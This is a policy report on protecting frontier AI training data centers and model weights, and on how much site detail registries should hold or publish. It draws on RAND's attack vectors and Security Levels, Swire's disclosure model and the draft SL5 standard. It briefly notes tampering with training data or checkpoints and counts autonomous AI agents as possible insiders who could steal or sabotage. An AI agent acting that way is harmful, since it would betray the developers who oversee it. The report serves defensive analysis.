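# Security of frontier AI training data centers and the case for keeping details out of public registries

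## What frontier training sites hold and what a registry records

Developers train frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, at sites that hold tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A training site can be a single data center or a group of linked buildings. An attacker could target the model itself, which is stored as a set of files, or the machinery that produces it. Governments, researchers and nearby residents have their own reasons for wanting to know where the sites are and what they contain, and several proposals would put this information in an official registry. People disagree about how much of that registry the public should see.

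The largest sites need as much electricity as a city. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the size of data centers from satellite images and permits, ranks SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis first, at 1,246 megawatts of IT power (capacity for computing hardware, excluding cooling). Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana follows at 1,037 megawatts, and Stargate Abilene in Texas, which serves OpenAI, at 824. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* puts the capital cost of the Indiana site at $39.3 billion so far and $72.9 billion by early 2028. For Abilene, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* gives $31.2 billion in November 2026. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives $35.8 billion for the Memphis site, but that latest figure dates from August, when the site had only 946 megawatts.

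These are outsiders' estimates. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* reports that the power figure is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. The estimates also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. A large site does not always work on one model, since its owner may split it among customers or use part of it for training and part for answering users' requests.

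### How a training site works

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, divides the computing side of an AI data center into four zones. The computing zone holds the chips, the storage zone holds data and models, the access zone connects the site to the outside world, and the management zone holds the tools administrators use to run the others. Power and cooling equipment surrounds all four zones.

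Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) documents the training of Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model, on a small cluster of 504 Nvidia chips, eight to a machine. In each training step, every chip processes its own share of the data and computes how the model should change. The chips then combine these changes across the cluster before the next step begins, so one slow machine delays all the others. Very fast links connect the chips inside each machine, and a supercomputer-grade network connects the machines. Files travel over a second, physically separate network, and management traffic travels over a third.

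The volume of internal traffic makes defence harder. Ordinary corporate security relies on inspecting data as it passes between parts of a network. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a review of existing standards by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that networks between AI chips have no points for such inspection, and that monitoring tools from office computing may not keep up with the throughput.

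Hardware fails often at this scale. Lablup cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on a cluster of up to 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. To avoid losing the whole run when hardware fails, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current state from which training can resume. The 504-chip cluster saved one about every 2 hours and 13 minutes during the main phase of training, with each machine writing about 20 gigabytes per save. Lablup counted 523 saves over 55 days, while the data in storage grew from about 450 to 963 terabytes, mostly because old checkpoints accumulated.

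Checkpoints complicate security because the file that lets a site resume training after an interruption is also, in the Foundation for American Innovation's phrase, "a portable copy of the model". A site accumulates many checkpoints and has to keep them where dozens or thousands of machines can read them quickly, because the chips sit idle until the files load (a median of 31 minutes in Lablup's data).

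The management network deserves as much attention as the storage. Most servers have a baseboard management controller, a separate processor that lets an administrator remotely restart the machine, change its settings or replace its firmware, even when the main operating system is off. Guo and Tomlinson list known weaknesses in these controllers, including leaked credentials and full remote access through insecure interfaces. An attacker who takes over the management network can move from one machine to the whole cluster, so the Foundation for American Innovation wants operators to treat it as their most sensitive network.

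Power and cooling equipment has its own computer controls, and an attack on them can shut down the computing. Some of this equipment is outdoors. Colossus 2 has batteries and rows of chillers beside its buildings and draws power from gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi. Developers have also begun to train single models across several locations. Microsoft, for example, connects distant data centers with dedicated fibre-optic cable. Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers could intercept traffic on such links, so the area that needs protection may extend beyond a site's fence.

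### Weights and what a copy is worth

Training produces the model weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned. They condense nearly everything the developer paid for: computing time, data and algorithmic improvements. Researchers at RAND (2024), an American policy institute, compared a thief with an honest competitor. The competitor must assemble all those inputs again, which had reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief needs chips to run the model, at a cost RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), and a description of the model's structure, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. These figures are now out of date, and a developer spreads the tens of billions of dollars that a large site costs over many training runs, but making a model still costs far more than running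 it, which is the reason to steal one.

A stolen copy is also outside the developer's control. Customers normally reach a model through a gateway in the access zone, where the operator can limit the number of requests, filter dangerous ones and log who asked for what. A thief who runs the weights on his own machines bypasses these controls. He can also train the copy further on any data he likes, as users of openly released models already do.

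Two facts somewhat limit the danger of theft. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, so an unusually large outflow of data can reveal a theft, and some high-security sites could cap the rate at which data leaves. The thief also needs enough chips of his own to use the model widely. However, an attacker can imitate a model without entering the site by sending the model huge numbers of questions and training a cheaper one on the answers. Hiding the site's location does not prevent this. RAND's report also introduced the Security Levels, a scale that runs up to SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines SL5 as protection that could plausibly thwart top-priority operations by the world's most cyber-capable institutions.

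### Four kinds of harm

Theft is the unauthorized copying of weights or other secrets. The original stays in place, so the developer may not notice. A thief needs to read the files and get them out, and can attempt both remotely or with an employee's help.

Tampering means secretly changing a model. An attacker might corrupt the training data or alter a checkpoint so that the finished model performs badly or behaves in ways its developer didn't intend. The attacker needs write access to the site's files, and the change has to get past the developer's tests, but there is no need to move terabytes of data out of the site.

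Saboteurs aim to stop the work. They can break into the cooling controls or physically damage a substation, and the victim, who usually notices at once, loses equipment and time. The site's address matters most for sabotage, at least when the attack is physical.

Misuse of compute means using rented or owned chips to train or run a system that the law forbids or that endangers others. It differs from the other three harms because the culprit may be a paying customer. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes that compute providers check their customers' identities, keep records of large jobs and in some cases refuse service. The information in a registry helps defend against this harm, but it could help an attacker carry out the other three.

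Insider threat applies to every item on the list. Guo and Tomlinson note that employees, contractors and administrators can use their existing access to steal or sabotage, and they also count autonomous AI agents as insiders. Insiders can learn a good deal about a site without a registry, though seldom everything.

### Registries of models, chips and data centers

A registry of models lists trained systems and records who developed each one, how much compute went into it, and perhaps what it can do. An entry need not mention a building. Researchers proposed such a registry in 2024. Its main users would be regulators who want to know which developers have passed some threshold of capability or compute. Cloud companies could supply part of the evidence. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals that would have them report how much compute each developer uses.

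Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that chips are better suited to regulation than data or algorithms because they are physical objects from a very concentrated supply chain. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a chip registry in which manufacturers and suppliers would report production volumes, specifications and sales to an international body. Export officials could then refuse licences to sellers with suspicious patterns, and inspectors could check the entries against factory logs and customs papers.

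A registry of data centers records where they are, which would help energy planners, local residents and officials who supervise AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* names the public, researchers, policymakers and investors as the audience for the institute's unofficial list. Inspectors under a future treaty could also use a registry. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes sites with more than the equivalent of 100,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip used as a common unit) as hard to hide. It says sites with 10,000 chips would probably be fairly easy to find too, but that this is uncertain for sites with 1,000 and that sites with fewer than 100 would be difficult to find. If that is right, a registry would be most useful to inspectors for finding smaller sites.

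In practice the types of registry overlap. A chip registry that follows each sale to the final user would record many of the same addresses as a data center registry.

### What an entry could contain

Epoch AI's page on New Carlisle suggests how much a registry entry might include, although the page is not from an official registry. The table lists the details on the page and the likely users of each.

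| Detail | The New Carlisle page | Likely users |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | An operational AI data center | Treaty inspectors, the public |
| Operator | Amazon, as owner of the chips | Regulators |
| Address | New Carlisle, Indiana, with satellite images | Residents, emergency services |
| Capacity | 1,037 megawatts, equal to about 818,000 H100s | Grid planners, researchers |
| Chip types | Amazon Trainium2 (an estimate) | Export-control officials |
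| Tenants | Anthropic | AI regulators |
| Building layout | 18 buildings in operation, 14 more to come | Planning and fire authorities |
| Security measures | Nothing | Auditors, security agencies |

Most of these details can be recorded at different levels of precision. A location can be given as a county or as exact coordinates, and capacity as a broad band or an exact figure for each building. Layout can range from the outline of the roofs, which a satellite can photograph, to a floor plan that marks the storage hall and the point where the cables enter. A rule that only permits or forbids "location" or "layout" therefore doesn't settle how much detail a registry may record.

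The company that uses a training site may not own it. SpaceXAI owns the chips at Colossus 1, but Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* records that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all of the site's capacity. A registry entry that named only the owner would mislead a regulator about whose models run there, but it would also hide from a thief the tenant's name, which is what makes the site worth targeting.

### Publishing, reporting in confidence and not collecting

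A government can publish a given detail in a public registry, require operators to report it in confidence to a restricted register open only to named authorities, or not collect it. Critics of a public registry often have good reasons against publication that do not apply to confidential reporting. For example, a regulator can know who rents a site without making that information public.

Confidential reporting also carries a security risk, because a central file on every site would be worth stealing. Sastry and colleagues list leaks of strategic and commercial information among the risks of governing compute. The risk grows as the records become more detailed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two registries of how chips are used. In the simpler one, operators log which projects ran and how large they were, but a dishonest operator could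 probably falsify the log. The more detailed one includes checkpoints and everything else needed to repeat a training run. It would allow much stricter checks, but anyone who copied it would have the model.

If a government does not collect sensitive details about a site, they cannot leak from its files, but officials cannot check information they never received. The company can still keep records. Heim and colleagues distinguish record keeping, in which a company stores information about the use of its machines, from reporting, in which it gives information to an authority. A law could require an operator to keep floor plans and access logs on its own premises and show them to visiting inspectors, which would avoid creating a central copy.

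A single registry can combine all of this through tiered access, which gives different readers different parts of the same record. The public might see the town, the owner and a rough power figure, while a regulator also sees the tenants and the exact number of chips, and only the operator keeps the description of the guards and alarms.

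## The arguments for withholding and for publishing

Some people who want an AI registry also want to keep hardware details out of it. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that every national government keep a central database of frontier models. Developers would register a model before releasing it publicly, then confirm or correct the entry twice a year. Those who failed to register would pay a fine proportional to their turnover, but they would face stronger pressure from customers, because businesses could legally use only registered frontier models.

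McKernon and colleagues point out that governments already keep registries of medicines, chemicals and nuclear materials, and that AI developers have few reporting duties by comparison. The registry they propose would collect only information that serves a stated purpose, and it would not license anyone or set safety standards. Each entry would name the developer and give the model's size, the compute and data used to train it, an outline of its architecture, its test results and the measures that protect it.

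### Four objections to hardware details

McKernon and colleagues accept that the location and size of computing clusters, along with detailed equipment lists, would help governments design and enforce rules on AI hardware. They still recommend against requiring such details, for four reasons.

One argument for withholding locations is the risk of physical attack. Anyone who knows where a cluster is could sabotage it, spy on it or endanger the people who work there. The cited source is guidance that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wrote for data center owners. It can help an owner decide what to protect, but it is weak evidence of how much publishing an address changes the odds of an attack. That depends heavily on how many attackers already have the address, and outsiders have located many large sites from satellite images and permits.

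They also expect cyberattacks to become easier if attackers know the type and amount of hardware at a site. This is plausible, because an intruder who knows which chips and servers a site uses can look up their known weaknesses in advance and practise on the same equipment. McKernon and colleagues give the theft of data from a specific data center as an example, citing a page about Meta on AI Lab Watch, a website that assesses AI companies' safety practices. Again, this is better evidence that the danger exists than of how large it is.

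The third worry is that the registry itself could leak. McKernon and colleagues fear that a breach would spread advanced development techniques or intensify the race between developers, and they cite the 2015 theft of US government personnel records. This objection is weaker for hardware than for other parts of the entry, because a list of chips reveals little about how a developer trains a model. It does reveal the scale of the effort, and Sastry and colleagues note that such figures could help a competitor or a rival state judge how much it would have to invest to catch up. But a rival could learn much the same from a model's compute total, which McKernon and colleagues want to collect.

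The final objection to publishing is political, because developers gain a competitive advantage from keeping their hardware private and may fight a law that takes it away. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, a later article that builds on the legal scholar Peter Swire's work, distinguishes between organisations keeping a secret because disclosure would help attackers and keeping it because disclosure would help competitors. A developer that resists reporting may have either motive, so legislators have to reckon with the resistance but cannot treat it as evidence that a detail is dangerous.

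McKernon and colleagues would still have developers report some information about hardware. This includes the total capacity, in arithmetic operations per second, of the clusters that train and run their models. Developers would also report whether a model runs on their own premises or in the cloud, and name any cloud provider. Less firmly, McKernon and colleagues recommend that developers report large increases in capacity, the total number of chips, and the chips' makers and models.

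Those weaker recommendations are hard to reconcile with the warning about cyberattacks, which was specifically about the type and amount of hardware. The difference is how precise the information is. A developer's total does not reveal what any one building contains if the developer uses several, but if it trains a model at a single site, the total reveals what that site contains. Together, a provider's name and a capacity can also identify a site. If a leaked entry named Amazon and gave a capacity equal to about 818,000 H100s, anyone with Epoch AI's public estimates could match it to New Carlisle without an address.

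### An objection to collection as well as publication

McKernon and colleagues propose withholding almost all of the registry from the public, not just a list of data centers. At first, only approved people in government would have access. The public could use a search page to check whether a developer had registered a particular model, but would see nothing else.

Their reasons for confidentiality overlap with their objections to hardware details. They list data center locations as potentially hazardous information, along with the names of people who have access to a model, the details of its structure and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. They add that a private registry would be quicker to set up because it would raise fewer legal questions, meet less resistance from companies and attract less public scrutiny. Residents who want to know about a nearby site might see the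 reduced scrutiny as a disadvantage.

The public would not see the entries anyway, so the recommendation to leave out hardware details must concern what the government itself holds. McKernon and colleagues confirm this by citing the risk "from storing this information". They therefore recommend not collecting addresses and equipment lists at all, though they leave room to revisit that choice as AI governance develops.

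The proposal would keep a data center's address out of the government's files but require developers to describe how they protect model weights, training data and source code. McKernon and colleagues suggest that this description might also cover emergency plans for a theft. It would probably be more useful than the address to someone who wants to steal a model, and its contents are much better protected than the address, which is fairly easy to discover.

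McKernon and colleagues also recommend that governments adopt a standard scale for security, such as RAND's Security Levels, which could reduce this risk. A registry could then record only the level that an auditor had confirmed, and the developer would keep the description of its security measures. A thief would learn much less about how to get in from a single grade than from a description, although he could use a full set of grades to find the easiest target.

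### Why governments want to know where compute is

Sastry and colleagues argue that to enforce safety requirements for training frontier models, a government must be able to detect violations, so it needs to know who has enough compute to train such a model. They considered public information too coarse on its own and pointed to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, which required companies with large clusters to report "the existence and location of these clusters" and their total computing power.

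They also expect this knowledge to help officials trace a harmful system to the company that hosts it, have the company shut it down, and find out who deployed it. The knowledge is also useful for forecasting, since the growth of compute gives some warning of what models may soon be able to do.

Not knowing what a rival is building can be dangerous for a country. Sastry and colleagues recall the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when mistaken estimates of Soviet missile numbers created political pressure in the United States to build more missiles. Large investments in compute might provoke a similar response if outsiders cannot check their purpose. But Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that sharing information can sometimes make a race worse.

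The case for knowing who controls compute is stronger than the case for knowing the addresses of data centers. Most AI development takes place on rented chips that customers use remotely, so a map of data centers would tell officials very little about which customers train which models. For this reason, Sastry and colleagues would combine such a map with identity checks on customers and reports of large jobs. Heim and colleagues, who want compute providers to carry out much of this work, deliberately focus on the companies that own and operate data centers rather than on the physical sites. A provider already knows from its billing records how much compute each customer used, and a regulator can request those records from the company's head office.

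Some tasks require a data center's location. Inspectors have to visit a site to count its chips, and the name of a legal entity is not enough for a fire service to send an engine. A government also needs the addresses of declared sites to recognise an undeclared one. None of these users needs the list to be public, but residents and researchers do, and their needs are the main argument for publishing it.

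Sastry and colleagues also fear leaks, including some that better computer security would not prevent. An official who has read every developer's reports may later work for one of those developers or for another country. Their remedies include exempting small-scale computing and designing each reporting requirement with information security in mind, so that officials ask only for what they need.

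#### Coordinated disclosure

Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, found a narrower use for data center locations. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) borrows a practice from software security, in which a researcher who finds a flaw in a program commonly tells the manufacturer first and allows time for a repair before telling the public. The paper proposes a similar process for when a developer or outside tester discovers that a model can do something dangerous, such as help to design a pathogen. The developer or tester would report the discovery to a government coordinator, who would pass serious cases to the agencies able to respond. These agencies might then assess the danger, prepare countermeasures or ask the developer to restrict access.

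A report would include the amount of compute, the training time, the number and variety of chips, how they are networked, and the location and provider of the compute. This covers nearly everything that McKernon and colleagues advise against collecting, and they cite the proposal as an example of the opposite view. O'Brien and colleagues would leave out the model's architecture, its training data and the techniques used to train and fine-tune it, because a thief could use them to build a competing system.

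Both proposals keep some information out of government files for fear of theft. McKernon and colleagues would record an outline of the architecture but no addresses, while O'Brien and colleagues would record the address but not the architecture. A leak of the O'Brien records would do less to help rivals copy a model, since an address doesn't help anyone design a neural network, but it would do more to help someone attack the building.

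The two proposals also differ in timing. McKernon and colleagues propose a standing registry of every model above a threshold, and they see no clear, immediate advantage in including hardware details. Under coordinated disclosure, the government would learn a site's location only after a model had triggered a report, when officials might have to act within days. The government's file would cover fewer sites, and each address would have an obvious use. But it would also single out the sites that trained the most dangerous models, so a leaked copy would help an attacker choose targets more than a leaked complete register would.

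O'Brien and colleagues propose to limit that risk by marking each report's sensitivity, keeping some parts with the coordinator, and exempting trade secrets from requests under the US Freedom of Information Act. They estimate that the office would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, including $1.5 million for technology and infrastructure. That looks small for an office whose files would interest foreign intelligence services.

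The institute has kept to this position. IAPS's later memo *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security* says the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency, should receive the reports. According to Digital Watch's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warns of frontier AI cybersecurity risks*, the institute asked the White House for stronger protection of model weights and better information sharing between companies and government after Anthropic's Mythos Preview model raised alarm about AI hacking in 2026. It evidently considers the two aims compatible.

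### Kerckhoffs's principle

Computer security specialists have argued about secrecy much longer than AI researchers have. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of rules for military ciphers. One of them, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

Some secrets are easier to replace than others. An army can change its cipher key overnight, but designing a new cipher machine may take years. If the army's security depends on keeping the machine's workings secret, a single captured machine exposes every message. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, applied the idea more widely when he advised virologists about publishing dangerous research, writing that security based on secrecy is "inherently fragile".

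The operator of a training site can change passwords, encryption keys, access badges and guard rotas in hours or days, but it can't move a gigawatt of computing equipment and its substation after a leak. A site that relies on a secret location for its safety therefore becomes permanently unsafe once attackers learn the location. Designers should assume that attackers have the address, recent satellite images and a good idea of which chips are inside.

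However, Kerckhoffs's principle is advice to assume that the enemy knows how a system works, and following it gives an army no reason to reveal its designs. The separate argument for publishing designs is that outsiders will find the flaws. This works well for ciphers and programs because researchers can attack a copy on their own computers without harming anyone, and when they find a weakness, the maker can send a fix to every user.

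Publishing details of a building brings much less of this benefit. Nobody may lawfully practice breaking in at New Carlisle. An expert who studied a published floor plan might notice that the cooling pipes run too close to the fence, but the owner might need months to move them, and anyone else could study the plan in the meantime. The owner could instead hire the expert to review the plan privately.

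The equipment inside a site is more like software, because many data centers use the same makes of baseboard management controller for remote administration, and a flaw in one model affects every site that uses it. Researchers can buy a unit, test it and warn the manufacturer, and a public warning then lets operators everywhere protect themselves. Researchers can do this without a list of who owns the device. Such a list is more useful to someone who already knows of a flaw and wants to find a site that has it. The cyberattack objection therefore has some force against publishing exact equipment lists, but little against publishing a broad description such as "Nvidia chips".

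### Swire's account of when disclosure helps

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Peter Swire (2004) argues that the computer security experts' slogan "there is no security through obscurity" and the wartime poster's warning that "loose lips sink ships" are each right under certain conditions. In his model, whether disclosure helps security depends on how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, which gives four cases.

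| | Defenders gain little | Defenders gain much |
|---|---|---|
| **Attackers gain little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Attackers gain much** | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

Open-source programmers assume that attackers would discover a flaw anyway and that publishing it will prompt someone to repair it. Armed forces assume that the enemy would learn a great deal from a convoy's sailing date and that publishing it would not improve the convoy's defences. When information is in the public domain, neither side gains much from disclosure, so there is little reason to suppress it. Where both sides gain, Swire proposes controlled sharing, in which only defenders receive the information.

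Swire's four cases suit a registry well because different details fall under different cases. The town and the owner of a very large site belong in the public domain, at least as far as security is concerned. Swire discusses how search engines enlarge that domain by making scattered facts easy to find, and satellite imagery has done the same for buildings. A guard rota is what Swire calls a military secret, as is the combination to a safe, his example of something that should stay hidden. The names of tenants and the exact number of chips are closer to information sharing, since both regulators and thieves could use them. A restricted register or tiered access would put this kind of sharing into practice.

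David Byrden (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, complained that Swire made the two slogans look more opposed than they are, because supporters of disclosure have never wanted to disclose everything. The same complaint applies to much of the argument about data centers, since very few people who want a public registry want it to contain floor plans.

Swire also explains that secrecy loses its value as attacks become more frequent, as attackers learn more from each one, and as they share what they have learned. A hidden alarm may well catch the first burglar to encounter it, but it is unlikely to catch the fifth if the first four have talked about it. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) describes Swire's model as "semi-mathematical". Its variables, such as L for the amount an attacker learns from each attack, are rated only as high or low.

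An attacker can usually try to break into a software program thousands of times from another country, learn from each failure and share the method with others. A saboteur who enters a training site may be arrested on the first attempt, with no chance to use what he learned in a second. Keeping details of the guards, patrols and interior layout secret can therefore help protect a site for years.

A training site faces both kinds of attacker. A thief who probes its network from abroad can try as often as any other hacker, so the operator should expect secrecy about the network to protect it only briefly.

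Swire concluded that computer security and physical security differ in their typical conditions, but that no difference between them is logical or necessary. Dave Aitel (2004), of the security company Immunity, told him on a mailing list that this was wrong. He argued that people notice when someone has stolen their chair but may not know whether someone hacked them today.

Aitel's example doesn't refute the model, which could include the chance of detection as another condition, but it matters a good deal for training sites. An operator whose defence depends on a secret needs to know when it has been exposed so that he can change it. He will probably notice if someone climbs the fence, but he may not notice an intrusion into a file server, and may go on relying on the secrecy of a network diagram that a foreign intelligence service has already copied. A government has the same problem if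 its restricted register leaks unnoticed.

### Estimating the marginal information

The arguments so far turn on marginal information, which is what a disclosure tells an attacker beyond what he could easily find anyway. A simple formula makes the idea more precise:

added risk = attempts × rise in success from the detail × chance the attacker lacks it × loss

Attempts are the number of attacks per year. The rise in success is how much learning the detail increases an attacker's chance of success. Loss is the damage a successful attack causes.

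In this example, which uses invented numbers, 98% of attackers could find a site's address without a registry, and 10% could find its security plan. For simplicity, each detail raises an attacker's chance of success by five percentage points.

| Detail | Rise in success | Chance the attacker lacks it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Security plan | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |

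Publishing the plan raises an attempt's chance of success by 45 times as much as publishing the address does. With ten attempts a year and a loss of $1 billion from each success, publishing the address would add $10 million a year to expected losses, and publishing the plan would add $450 million.

The address would score lower than the plan even with the largest possible rise. Five points may be too low for an address, since a saboteur can't attack a building he can't find. But if the address turned certain failure into certain success, a rise of 1, the product would be 0.02, still less than half the plan's score. The score is low because of the assumption that nearly everyone can find the address. If only 30% of attackers could find a small, unmarked site, the chance of lacking the address would be 0.7, and the product with the original five-point rise would be 0.035. So the case for withholding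 an address is much stronger for obscure sites than for famous ones.

The formula can also handle confidential reporting if one multiplies the score by the chance that the register leaks. If this chance is 10%, the security plan in a restricted register scores 0.0045, more than four times the score of the address in a public one. On these assumptions, a government that published addresses and left security plans with the operators would run a smaller risk than one that hid the addresses and collected the plans. A real leak might be worse than the score suggests, because it would expose every site at once and because the people most able to break into a government register are also among the most able to use what they find.

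The formula has no term for the benefits of disclosure, which make up half of Swire's model. It also treats each detail separately, although details can be more dangerous in combination. A site's address, the name of the developer renting it, and which of its 18 buildings holds the developer's storage may each be of little use to a thief without the others. A registry that assessed each detail alone could approve all three for publication, even though together they would show him where the storage is.

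The formula's most serious omission, when applied to a public list, is that the list itself could increase the number of attempts. The formula treats that number as fixed, so it includes only people who would have attacked anyway. Someone with a grievance against AI companies who would never search through planning permits might act if an official page gave him a name, a map and a capacity figure, even if all of it was already public.

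Suppose each of the ten yearly attempts has a 10% chance of success, and publishing the address raises that chance to 10.1%. The expected number of successful attacks then rises from 1 to 1.01 a year. If the list also inspires one more attempt by an equally capable attacker, that attempt adds another 0.101, about ten times as much as the first increase. Even an unskilled attacker with a 1% chance of success would add about 0.01, doubling the first increase.

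A list that ranks sites by size could also raise the loss by directing attackers to the sites where an hour's interruption causes the largest loss. Publishing an entry for one site on a county website, where residents will look for it, avoids some of this effect, as does giving capacity in broad bands. An official national ranking would probably inspire fewer new attempts today than it would have in 2024, because Epoch AI already publishes a ranking that anyone tempted by such a list can read.

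## Threat analyses and security standards for training sites

A published detail helps some attackers more than others, depending on what they can already do. AI developers keep much of their security planning private, so analysts have based their work largely on attacks against other well-defended organisations. The most influential analysis is still RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights, which introduced the vocabulary that later standards use.

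### RAND's list of attacks

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 people from frontier AI companies and six national security officials. They listed 38 attack vectors, meaning methods that bring an attacker closer to a model's weights. They included most of these because somebody had used them successfully against a real system. They also included some methods, mainly specific to AI, that most of the experts who commented considered new but likely, and a few that several experts said states had used, although no public evidence existed.

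The vectors fall into nine categories. The last column of the table is inferred from the nature of each attack and is not a RAND finding.

| Category | Vectors | Details that would help the attacker most |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Equipment and software lists |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Names of staff |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Security products in use |
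| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Where extra copies of the weights are |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | AI software in use |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Address and layout |
| Unauthorized physical access | 7 | Address, layout and guards |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Supplier list |
| Human intelligence, such as bribery | 5 | Names of staff and investors |

A site's address would help an attacker most with two of the nine categories, which contain ten of the 38 attack vectors, including one that involves devices kept off-site. Lists of equipment, suppliers and staff would help with most of the rest. This count is only a rough guide, because some methods are much easier than others. RAND also considered only theft, and the address matters more for sabotage.

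RAND sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable states). Experts then scored how feasible each attack vector was for each class, from 1 to 5. They assumed the victim was an average technology company with basic defences, so a high score does not mean that the method would work at a well-defended training site. Eight vectors scored 1 for the three lower classes but higher for the two upper ones, which consist mainly of states. A company that planned only for criminals might overlook these eight.

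The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking, such as the theft of passwords. They disagreed widely about physical break-ins, attacks through suppliers and the recruitment of insiders, although they agreed that insiders are a major risk. A registry's designers most need expert opinion on these disputed categories, because that is where addresses, floor plans and supplier lists matter most.

Attackers' costs are also hard to estimate. RAND found prices from $10,000 to $2.5 million for a zero-day, a software flaw that the product's maker doesn't yet know about. But a state that already has a stock of zero-days pays very little to reuse one. Earlier RAND research found that outsiders took a median of five years to discover a flaw that an attacker had already found. A state could therefore use an exact equipment list for years to identify which of its zero-days apply to a site.

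#### How often attacks happen

RAND's scores estimate the chance that a single operation succeeds, not how many operations take place, so the same score can correspond to very different levels of danger. If an attack has a 5% chance of success, two independent attempts have about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, and 20 have about a 64% chance. RAND describes the leading cyber nations as able to run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but that is their total capacity across all targets.

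The number of known attacks is only a minimum. RAND notes that most advanced intruders stay in a system for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of had never become public. Outsiders cannot check this claim, and even if it is true, it does not show how many of those operations targeted AI companies. Threat analysis can therefore help estimate how much publishing a detail raises an attacker's chance of success, but not how many attacks to expect in a year.

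### The five Security Levels

Each Security Level describes the protection needed against one class of attacker. RAND's list of minimum measures for each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, login with a second factor | Not specified |
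| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Fewer people with access, interfaces that resist copying | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state institutions | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters | 8 |

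Confidential computing means processing data inside a protected part of a chip, so that even the machine's administrator can't read it. Layered defences matter because an attacker with many zero-days can probably defeat any single one.

RAND's experts largely agreed on the first two security levels but not on the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a limit of a few dozen, which others considered unnecessary or impractical.

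A single grade can also hide a weak point, and an attacker needs only one route to the weights. If a site met SL4 for network security but only SL2 for staff vetting, a determined thief would target the staff.

### The SL5 Standard

Thiergart and colleagues published the first draft of the SL5 Standard in March 2026. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of security specialists from AI companies, data center operators and government. The Task Force wants developers to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chip features. It adds them to SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, which many high-security organisations already use.

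The draft assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. The attacker can work for years, spend up to $1 billion, and use infrastructure and secret access that a state has built up over decades. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle site has cost about 40 times that budget so far. Hiding a site's address would offer little protection against such an attacker, since a leading state has its own satellites.

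Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider a developer that is close to automating its own AI research. They expect such a company to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. That makes strict isolation more practical, because the model would not have to serve millions of customers over the internet.

#### Isolated network and weight enclaves

Under the draft, the developer trains and runs its protected models on a network with no connection to outside networks. The network may link several sites and offices if each meets all of the standard's requirements. Traffic between them has to pass through two encryption devices in a row, made by different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one device does not expose the traffic.

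This network contains weight enclaves, which are smaller isolated areas for the machines that need direct access to the weights. Only tested and digitally signed code may run there. Researchers can't write and run programs interactively in an enclave, and experiments that an AI model designs must run in confined environments outside it.

The chips provide another barrier. Data must stay encrypted until it reaches the accelerator (the specialised AI chip), which decrypts it for the calculation and encrypts it again so the rest of the machine can't read it. Current products don't fully meet this requirement. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor to help isolate their memory, and Thiergart and colleagues point out that chipmakers' security claims exclude physical attacks, which researchers have begun to test in laboratories.

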